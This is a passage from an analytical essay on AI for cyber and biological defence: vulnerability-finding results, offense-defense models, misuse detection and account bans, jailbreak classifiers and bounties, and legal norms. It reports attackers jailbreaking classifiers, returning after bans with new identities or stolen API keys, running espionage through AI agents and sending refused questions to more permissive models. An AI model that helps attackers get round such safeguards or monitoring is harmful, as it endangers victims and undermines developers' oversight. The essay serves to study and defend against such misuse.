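The cleanest test of AI-assisted defence is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the 2025 final, the teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Because the organisers knew the right answers, the score is more trustworthy than a company's account of its own product. But the teams did not have to persuade maintainers to accept the patches, a step that turned out to be the slow part elsewhere.

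The companies reported the other results themselves. In 2025, Google said its Big Sleep agent had found a flaw that attackers were about to use in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google also said that year that another agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Before it set up Daybreak, OpenAI said its Aardvark agent found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects.

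The largest numbers come from Project Glasswing, whose roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software by late May 2026. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic thinks they moved this quickly largely because they were fixing their own code.

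Results have been different for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and counted 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those the model had rated serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were confirmed as serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

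By November the total had reached 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 (0.6%) as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counted nearly 12,000 new findings since September and only 15 new fixes. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in how people judge a rival source.

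The true number of fixes is probably higher. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched in September, while its ledger showed 202. Maintainers also shouldn't be blamed for the whole gap, because only 7,349 findings had reached the ledger by November and they can't fix flaws that haven't been reported to them.

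Some of the reports were wrong or exaggerated. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Schneier had already called the data fishy in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details.

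It is unclear how much harm all this prevented. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. The low count could mean either that most of these flaws were of little use to attackers or that defenders fixed them first. Better code also doesn't block most of the ways attackers get in. Exploits started 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and many of the rest began with stolen access or a persuasive phone call.

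Large software companies have shown that they can repair flaws quickly when they own the code. Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, or roughly 490 a month, compared with around 100 a month in 2025. Administrators then have to test and install them. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished checking them. This gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw, but the customer takes on the risk of a bad patch. Anthropic has said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

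### When more searching helps the defender

Better search tools can help either side, depending on how many flaws each has already found. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model this for zero-days. A system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D) / N

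Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 20, the attacker has 16 zero-days. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25, but if each finds 90, the attacker has nine. More searching by both sides helps attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps defenders, because they have found nearly all the flaws.

In this model a flaw stops mattering as soon as the defender finds it. A simple way to account for repair time is to replace D with f × D, where f is the share of the defender's discoveries already fixed on users' machines. The table gives the number of flaws the attacker can still use.

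| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | All repaired (f = 1) | Half repaired (f = 0.5) | One in ten repaired (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 18 | 19.6 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 81.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 90 |

When defenders repair half or fewer of the flaws they find, the later phase never arrives, and every improvement in the search tools both sides share leaves the attacker with more flaws to use. Mozilla, which fixed what it found, is close to the first column. The open-source projects in Anthropic's ledger are, so far, beyond the last column. The argument that finding flaws favours defenders therefore applies only to defenders who can fix them.

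Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated, but people who use similar models may find the same flaws, as the OpenSSH team has noticed. This overlap favours defenders, provided that they repair the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them all the time, which makes defence harder because defenders have to find flaws faster than they appear.

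A later paper, *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), models discovery and repair as separate investments. If the best plan includes both, making repair cheaper leads the defender to do more repair and less discovery. A developer that wants its AI model to help defenders might therefore do more good by making patches cheaper to write and test than by finding the next 10,000 flaws.

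### From a known pathogen to a vaccine

The COVID-19 response shows how fast defenders can work in biology with almost unlimited funding. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020.

| Defence against COVID-19 | Time after the genome |
|---|---|
| WHO publishes a laboratory test protocol | Within a week |
| First volunteer receives a trial vaccine | 65 days |
| First authorisation of a vaccine after a large trial (UK) | 326 days |
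| US authorises Paxlovid, a pill designed against the virus | About 23 months |

COVID-19 vaccines were developed in record time. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut development time to 100 days. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths.

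AI help with vaccine design would not have saved much of that time. Moderna and its government partners settled their vaccine's design two days after the genome was published. Trials, manufacturing and regulatory review took nearly all the remaining time. A model may speed up parts of those steps too, for example by analysing trial data, but it can't make volunteers' immune systems respond sooner. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges this limit: "Biology is physical".

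Learning how someone could make a pathogen more dangerous is a long way from protecting people. Suppose a scientist discovers a change that would help a virus spread. To turn this into protection, others have to design a vaccine against the altered virus, test it, make billions of doses and persuade people to take them, while an attacker needs to do none of this. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a software flaw is harmless once both sides know about it, but a dangerous mutation remains as usable as before.

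*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses this contrast to argue against applying computer security's habits to decisions about publishing risky AI research. Many AI researchers had adopted the security community's view that openness helps defenders. It often does for software, because maintainers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it can be installed automatically over the internet. Attackers may well have found the flaw anyway. Some viruses have no such remedy (HIV still has no vaccine). Openness helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

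*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) raises the same concern even when the defender has a better model than the attacker. A very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument also exposes a gap in the case for leniency in cyber. The owner of the software learns about a flaw when a researcher publishes it, but not when a model privately tells an attacker. Anthropic cites the security community's belief in finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly, but this supports answering only to the extent that the people who ask then report or fix what they find. Most probably do, since most are working on their own code.

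### What biologists gain from dangerous knowledge

Vaccine researchers can reasonably reply that a fast response depends on years of earlier research. Moderna could design its COVID-19 vaccine in two days only because scientists had spent years studying how related coronaviruses enter human cells, and had learned to hold a key viral protein in the shape the immune system needs to see. In Rwanda in 2024, doctors began giving a trial vaccine nine days after the government declared an outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, because a candidate already existed. A classifier that blocks most of virology would hinder this kind of work, and the harm would appear years later, when a vaccine wasn't ready.

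Surveillance is the more contested example. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of the research said health authorities learned from it which mutations to look for, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did compile an inventory of genetic changes to watch for in H5N1. Critics answered that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the genome, and that samples from farms and markets are too few and arrive too late for a list to give much warning. Scientists can now also measure the effects of many mutations on a single viral protein, using a virus that can't spread by itself. This gives much of the same information without making a more dangerous pathogen, although the results could still interest an attacker.

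OpenAI is trying to give this help to defenders without giving it to everyone. In May 2026 it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors selected developers' use of GPT-Rosalind, its life science research model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists partners including Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs possible treatments and vaccines. CEPI also has access, for its 100-day target and its work on an Ebola outbreak. The plan OpenAI published in June adds early-warning systems, better respirators and cleaner indoor air. Respirators and clean air are especially valuable because they work against pathogens nobody has identified yet.

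These announcements describe intentions, so it is too early to say how much time the programme will save. But OpenAI excludes dangerous gain-of-function research from the approved uses, which suggests it thinks defenders can do a great deal without that help. If so, a narrow block on making pathogens more dangerous hinders defenders little, and much less than a block on vaccine design or outbreak analysis would.

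### Systems that nobody patches

Some computer systems are as hard to protect as people are. The controllers that run pumps, furnaces and power stations can stay in service for decades. Installing a patch may require stopping the plant, and the manufacturer may have stopped issuing patches or gone out of business. For such equipment, f is close to zero, so an attacker can keep using almost every flaw that anyone finds.

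Shevlane and Dafoe's closest comparison is with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. There was no simple remedy short of replacing the whole system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Owners of old network equipment can also face a choice between replacing it and leaving it vulnerable. In November 2026 SonicWall urged customers to replace an entire generation of its firewalls immediately.

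Knowing about a flaw has some value even when nobody can patch it, because the owner of a vulnerable controller can disconnect it from the internet, restrict who may send it commands or monitor it more closely. The owner needs to know which machine is at risk, but rarely needs a working exploit. Anthropic's decision to treat security assessments of industrial control systems as high-risk therefore makes sense as a limit on attack techniques, but it is harder to justify when it stops a small water company from finding out which controllers to disconnect.

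Defenders in biology also need some help that sounds dangerous. After Microsoft's team found a gap in DNA screening software, developers updated the software to address it. Looking for such gaps is much closer to scanning code for bugs, even though a request to do it sounds like a request to evade biosecurity checks. A vetted screening company has as good a claim to that help as a programmer has to help with finding bugs.

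## Detecting misuse and learning from repeated attempts

Patches and vaccines limit what an attack can do. An AI developer can also limit how many attacks one person carries out, by noticing the misuse and banning the account. This works against attackers who have to succeed many times to do great harm, as most criminal hackers do, but it offers little protection against someone who needs to succeed only once.

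### How many attacks come before a ban

Suppose an attacker uses a model for one attack after another. The developer catches each attempt with probability d, stops it and bans the account, while every attempt it misses succeeds. The chance of exactly k successes before the ban is d × (1 − d)^k, so the average number of successes is

(1 − d) / d

If the developer catches one attempt in five (d = 0.2), the attacker succeeds four times on average before being caught. If each attack does $100,000 of damage, a figure invented for illustration, the total is $400,000. The victims suffer, but an economy can absorb losses of this size. If the developer learned to catch half of all attempts, the average would fall to one successful attack.

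If a single success causes a pandemic, the attacker has an 80% chance of causing one at the first attempt, and there may be no second attempt to learn from. To keep the expected loss at $400,000 when a success costs $10 trillion, the developer could miss only about one attempt in 25 million. If laboratory obstacles left only a 0.1% chance that a missed attempt led to a pandemic, the developer could miss one in 25,000. No one has shown that a monitoring system can come close to even that rate.

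The formula assumes that the developer stops the attempt it catches. If staff review conversations only afterwards, the attack they catch has already happened, so the average rises to 1/d, or five attacks instead of four. For theft, that means one more victim, but even a reviewer who catches every attempt could be too late to prevent a pandemic.

### When banned attackers return

An attacker who opens ten accounts in turn gets ten times as many successes, or 40 in the example. More generally, if a banned attacker returns with probability r each time, the average number of accounts is 1/(1 − r), and the average number of successes is

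(1 − d) / (d × (1 − r))

With r at 0.9, the attacker uses ten accounts. Identity checks that cut r to 0.5 would reduce the 40 successes to eight. Raising d from 0.2 to 0.5 instead would reduce them to ten, so making it harder for attackers to return can help as much as better detection.

Banned users can often return easily. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operators of the platform behind the chikungunya grant application. They regained access within days, and within weeks they were developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes Russian-speaking malware developers who used temporary email addresses for one-off ChatGPT sessions and made a small improvement to their malware in each. A ban has almost no effect on such people, because they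 had already planned to abandon the account.

Some attackers use other people's accounts by stealing API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model. The owner of the key is then billed for the attacker's use and comes under suspicion for it. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys.

Both sides can learn from a ban. In the invented example below, the attacker uses three accounts.

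| Who learns | Chance of catching each attempt, by account | Average successes | Damage at $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20%, 20%, 20% | 12 | $1.2 million |
| The developer | 20%, 40%, 80% | 5.75 | $575,000 |
| The attacker | 20%, 10%, 5% | 32 | $3.2 million |

Frequent misuse is therefore manageable only if the developer learns faster than the attackers. According to Anthropic, one Russian espionage group automated its learning by using AI agents that checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote the malware until they no longer did.

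### Why biology got real-time blocking first

Monitors have more chances to detect biological misuse than the simple formula implies. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to develop a weapon. If a monitor noticed only 5% of dangerous questions, someone who asked 50 of them would have about an 8% chance of going unnoticed (0.95 to the power of 50).

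This assumption explains why Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks. Someone who needs 50 answers gains little from a jailbreak that works on only one question. An 8% chance of missing a pandemic is far too high, and the true chance could be higher because one good disguise might get past the monitor every time. So Anthropic used classifiers to block answers as the model wrote them. It also ran slower monitoring systems, which judge conversations more accurately but, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges, don't let the company intervene right away.

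Anthropic had tested an earlier set of classifiers in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight, and they spent an estimated 50 hours each on average. People who had answered seven needed at least three more hours for the eighth. Participants also had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker wouldn't have. However, the classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat.

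Such tests let a developer learn from repeated attempts without waiting for a real attack. Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for each report of a universal jailbreak and hired firms to watch black markets for others. When it learns of a jailbreak, it can have a model write many variations and train the classifier to block them, aiming to fix the weakness within days or weeks. Developers can learn some of this from real attackers in cyber, but in biology they have to learn almost all of it from people posing as attackers.

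Anthropic admitted that its 2025 safeguards gave less protection when a user needed only a few answers. This weakness matters more with trained scientists, who need less guidance. In one 2026 case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the proposal aimed to weaken the virus. If the aim had been different, a reviewer checking the next day would have been too late to stop the application from being written.

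Anthropic relied on later review and bans for cyber misuse into 2026. That was reasonable while attacks were slow and small, but by 2026 many were fast and large. In one breach, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A review the next morning would be too late to stop the first attack, and counting the second as one attack worth $100,000 would greatly understate the harm. Attacks like these are a good argument for real-time blocking in cyber, even though no single theft does as much harm as a pandemic.

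Anthropic now uses both methods in cyber. When it launched Fable 5, it said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect them before attackers used them widely.

### Keeping the records

A developer can review only the conversations it keeps. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required all traffic on its Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and traffic through other companies' cloud services. It has promised not to train models on these records, to log every time a person looks at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases.

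The chikungunya case shows why Anthropic wanted the rule. The platform sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention, which means the developer keeps no record of what users ask. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through such services even after the bans.

Thirty days of records are more useful for detecting cyber misuse than biological misuse. They cover all of a three-hour breach and most of a month-long campaign. For a six-month biological project, only the most recent month of questions would be on file, unless an earlier question had already attracted attention.

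The trusted access programmes depend on records even more, because their members face fewer blocks. Anthropic requires data retention in its Cyber Verification Program so that it can look for misuse by approved users, and it can narrow or withdraw their access. But organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos may use the programme without retention. Anthropic plans to replace this exception by having eligible organisations store the records in cloud systems they control.

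To limit the use of stolen keys, the programme also requires members of its lowest tier to stop using API keys by 15 December 2026. Until then, their keys expire every seven days. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so a weekly expiry would have interrupted them twice.

### What developers have caught

Published cyber cases show that developers find serious attackers, but often after data has been stolen. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code to extort money from organisations including hospitals and government bodies. The criminal had Claude help choose which data to steal and write the ransom demands.

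A month later, Anthropic found the espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002. It first noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, according to its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and then spent about ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the attackers had automated 80% to 90% of the work. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that they had breached a small number of their targets.

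The table adds three operations from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

| Operation | Harm before Anthropic stopped it | Known timing |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | 17 organisations targeted, with some demands above $500,000 | One month |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | About 30 organisations targeted, a small number breached | Noticed in mid-September, about ten days to investigate |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Over a terabyte taken from one technology provider, and access to tens of millions of airline passenger records | Some breaches within hours |
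| French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions | One month |
| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha, 2026 | About 50 organisations targeted, student and citizen data stolen | Over a dozen possible zero-days found in one month |

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence about the average attacker. They do show that one person can do a great deal of damage before being banned. The hacktivist had combined stolen data with tens of millions of leaked records in a site where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name. Closing the account used to help build the site did not make those records private again.

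Individual requests often don't reveal who is dangerous. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) reports on Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, limited to those with enough detail to assess. One attacker, GTG-1002, got the maximum risk score of 100 because an AI agent ran the operation, although it used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. The share of medium- and high-risk attackers in the study rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection could explain part of the rise.

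Most of these attacks looked familiar, which gives defenders an advantage. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster. Anthropic found no wholly new kind of attack in its 2026 cases either. A company that watches for stolen passwords and unusual downloads can therefore catch an AI-assisted intruder even if the AI developer misses the misuse.

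In biology, the most useful warning came when Anthropic's classifier blocked the chikungunya application. The investigation that followed uncovered a platform serving dozens of researchers. In another case, a researcher sent thousands of messages over several weeks to plan work on bird flu that could spread between mammals. The classifiers kept this researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help.

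Investigators still had to guess at the aim of this work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*. Even an honest answer from the user might not reveal the aim, since most of the scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

### Naming the attacker

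Governments can do more than ban an account if they learn who was behind it. In biology, identifying the person responsible can take years. Someone posted the anthrax letters in September and October 2001, and the FBI spent much of the next several years investigating the wrong scientist, Steven Hatfill, who later received a settlement worth $5.8 million. New genetic methods eventually led the FBI to a flask of anthrax at a US Army laboratory and to Bruce Ivins, who worked there and had helped the investigators analyse the letters. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Research Council panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

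The letters included a statement that they contained anthrax, but officials did not immediately recognize the Rajneeshee cult's 1984 poisoning of salad bars in Oregon as an attack. Health officials first blamed restaurant workers and learned the truth about a year later, when the cult's leader publicly accused some of his own followers.

Governments have usually been quicker to attribute large cyberattacks. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya within eight months, and US sanctions followed a month later. US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry about 16 months after it spread, and in 2020 they charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Attackers leave behind code, server records and payments that investigators can compare with earlier attacks, and intelligence agencies may have been watching the same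 groups for years.

But neither Russia nor North Korea handed over the people charged, and both countries' hackers continued. The Russian unit behind NotPetya attacked Ukraine's power grid again in 2022, and the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Nobody can check whether there would have been more attacks without the charges, but naming hackers didn't stop those whose governments protect them.

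Publicly naming criminals works better when they live in or travel to countries that will arrest them. Sanctions can also hurt criminals who avoid those countries, because American victims who pay them risk breaking the law. US sanctions in 2019 made business harder for the Russian ransomware group Evil Corp but didn't stop it. The group switched between brands of ransomware so that victims wouldn't know whom they were paying.

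A government that caused a pandemic would have much more reason to fear retaliation than one that sheltered a ransomware gang. But that fear depends on how likely others are to prove who was responsible, and Anthropic notes that it would be hard to tell a deliberate release of chikungunya from a natural outbreak. An apocalyptic cult might not care about punishment. Even if investigators could identify the attacker quickly and with certainty, they would start only after people had fallen ill, so deterrence can't replace safeguards against the worst biological attacks.

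AI companies' records could make attribution easier. Anthropic identified two members of the Changsha group as university students, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. But AI also makes attribution harder, because a lone amateur can now run the kind of campaign that once pointed to a state. When attackers use stolen keys, the first person investigators identify may be a victim.

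### What monitoring misses

When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer can't see what they do, block requests, keep records or ban them. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally. The operators of the chikungunya platform got around Claude's safeguards more simply, by sending the questions Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model.

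OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so each company may see only a part that looks harmless. Companies can share what they find, but not records of a model that nobody monitors. Stricter monitoring may therefore reduce the cases a developer sees partly by driving attackers elsewhere.

The number of banned accounts doesn't show how many attackers a developer has missed. If the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study were 80% of those that belonged in it, Anthropic missed 208, but if they were only 10%, it missed 7,488. Anthropic's report that it found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos is encouraging, but it also can't account for any hacking that Anthropic failed to detect.

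Extortionists have to announce themselves to their victims to get paid, so investigators can partially check how much misuse AI companies detect by comparing it with known attacks. This is harder for espionage because spies try to stay hidden. The Russian group took over its targets' WhatsApp accounts and turned off read receipts so that the targets wouldn't notice. The argument that developers can learn from frequent, visible misuse is therefore much stronger for ransomware than for espionage.

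Failed biological attacks can leave no victims to report them. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over Tokyo in 1993, but the Japanese authorities did not learn of it until after the cult's sarin attack on the subway in 1995. By then the cult had failed about ten times with biological weapons, and nobody had stopped it from trying again.

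## The norms and laws each field already had

Governments and professional bodies had rules for both fields long before AI companies did. Computer security law mostly governs what people do to computers, and usually asks whether the owner authorised it. Biological law also punishes harmful conduct, but it controls who may hold dangerous materials, which laboratories may work with them and, occasionally, what scientists may share. AI developers' rules resemble these older ones in several ways, which may partly explain why their safeguards treat the two fields differently.

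### Hacking law and the owner's permission

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A penetration tester who has the owner's permission therefore doesn't break this law. Other parts of the act cover damaging a machine, trafficking in passwords and extortion.

In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a number plate in a police database had not exceeded his authorised access. He was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. It is usually easier to check whether someone had permission to enter a system than why they wanted to.

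This test puts independent researchers at legal risk because they often look for flaws in other people's systems without asking first. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge them for good-faith research, which means testing in a way designed to avoid harm and using the results mainly to improve security. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify. The policy doesn't stop state prosecutors or private lawsuits, and a later attorney general can withdraw it.

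The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty with more than 70 members, requires them to punish anyone who makes or distributes a program designed mainly for hacking offences, but only if that person intends it to be used for one. The treaty expressly protects authorised testing. Germany adopted a version in 2007 that alarmed security researchers, because they routinely write and share such programs. Two years later, its Constitutional Court held that the German law didn't cover a program just because a criminal could use it.

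Governments came closest to restricting security knowledge through the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls. In 2013, after European companies sold spyware to repressive governments, the members added controls on systems for running "intrusion software" and on the technology for developing it. When the United States proposed a rule to implement the controls in 2015, security companies objected that an engineer might need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a flaw. Katie Moussouris, who would later review Amazon's report on Fable 5, was one of the experts who helped US negotiators get the controls reworded. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

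### Biological law and control over materials

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or keeping biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The same bacteria can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. Like hacking law, biological law lets people do dangerous work for a good reason. But the convention has no inspectors, and talks on adding a verification system collapsed in 2001.

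In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, who had links to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by mail from a supplier in Maryland. Merely owning the bacteria had long been legal in the US, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over what he had told the supplier. Congress ordered controls on transfers of dangerous agents in 1996 and extended them to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001.

Under US weapons statutes, prosecutors no longer have to show that someone with a biological agent planned an attack. A person can go to prison for up to ten years for knowingly having an agent of a type or in a quantity that research or another peaceful purpose doesn't reasonably justify. Unauthorised possession of the smallpox virus carries a prison sentence of at least 25 years. Hacking law has no real equivalent, and a person can generally keep a collection of working exploits without committing a crime.

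The select agent rules also require laboratories that hold listed agents to register, keep security plans and accept inspections. These laboratories need advance approval for certain experiments, such as some that would make an agent resistant to drugs.

Restrictions on knowledge are much narrower. Since 1999 it has been a federal crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, including a biological one, if the teacher intends the lesson to further a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans one. Someone who writes a virology textbook has no such intent or knowledge, and a company whose chatbot answers a stranger's question probably has none either. An AI developer that blocks most professional virology restricts far more than this law does.

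The US government has relied mainly on its power as a funder to control research that could make pathogens more dangerous. In May 2024 it published a policy requiring institutions to review work on a wider range of biological agents, with stricter review for experiments that might create a pathogen with pandemic potential. The day before the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, a deadline they missed. Under the order, researchers who broke the new funding terms could make their employers ineligible for federal life science grants for up to five years.

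Rules attached to research funding have little effect on a company that pays for its own research. If the company also avoids listed agents, it may escape most federal review, so biology's legal controls are strict for some laboratories and weak for others.

### Disclosure and restraint

Security researchers developed their own norms partly because software companies ignored their reports. In the 1990s, many researchers published flaws in full on mailing lists, which embarrassed companies into fixing them but also gave attackers the details. Coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher gives the company time to prepare a patch before publishing, became the usual compromise.

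Companies then began paying for reports of security flaws. Netscape offered an early bug bounty for its web browser in 1995, and in 2016 the US Defense Department invited hackers to test some of its public websites. A bug bounty usually lists the systems people may test and the methods they may use. The owner can therefore authorise thousands of strangers at once without knowing their education or employment.

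Biologists rely more on institutions. In 1974 leading scientists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for such work. Institutions that receive NIH funding must have committees review many of these experiments, some before they begin. An independent biologist can't get the same standing by promising to report their findings.

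Journal editors provide a second check. In 2003 a group of them agreed that they might occasionally need to change or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefit to society. Otherwise, biologists publish their methods in detail, as other scientists do, so that colleagues can repeat the work.

Many developers of biological AI tools also release them openly. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading tools, which found that 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. Anyone can download such a tool without belonging to an institution, so the restraint exercised by journal editors and biosafety committees hasn't carried over to much of the field's software.

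### The H5N1 papers

Two studies of bird flu that spread between ferrets were the biggest test of restraint in publishing. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted the other to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that both journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board had no power to order this, but the journals held the papers back while the debate continued.

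The board wanted health officials and qualified researchers to receive the missing details privately, but nobody had a system for doing this. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and then keep the information from spreading. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, most of the experts concluded that such a system wasn't practical in the short term and favoured publishing in full after a delay.

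In March the board looked at revised versions of both papers and changed its advice. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to six. Its members had heard more about how the findings could help surveillance, and Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Critics on the board thought the new meeting had given too much time to people who wanted publication. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

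The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal, because it considered this an export of sensitive technology. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the government could require one, but an appeal court set that ruling aside two years later without deciding whether it could. So even in biology, and even for work that experts feared could start a pandemic, restraint only delayed publication by months.

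Security had a smaller dispute of the same kind in August 2008, when three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a conference talk on weaknesses in Boston's subway tickets. The transit agency persuaded a judge to block the talk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, although the organisers had already handed out the slides. Ten days later another judge lifted the order because he thought the act probably covered sending harmful code to a computer, not speaking to an audience.

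Both disputes ended in favour of openness, but influenza researchers paused this type of work for about a year, and the US government began requiring institutions to look for dual-use risks from the start of a project, when they could still change it. Security researchers, by contrast, kept giving talks about flaws.

AI developers partly avoid the main difficulty the board faced in 2011. A journal article is either public or not, but a model can give one virologist a detailed answer and everyone else a weaker one. A trusted access programme is close to the system the board wanted and couldn't find. Because the board gave up on selective sharing for practical reasons, the precedent is a poor argument against restricting models.

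### What AI developers took over

Anthropic has adopted existing cybersecurity practices, most clearly the bug bounty. In June 2026, it opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to run bug bounties. It also promised to take part in a new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires members that sell security services to limit those services to code and systems that the customer owns or operates. This rule resembles the authorisation test in hacking law, but the programme's page cites no statute. A company could reach the same rule without drawing on the law, because owners have a legitimate reason to test their own systems.

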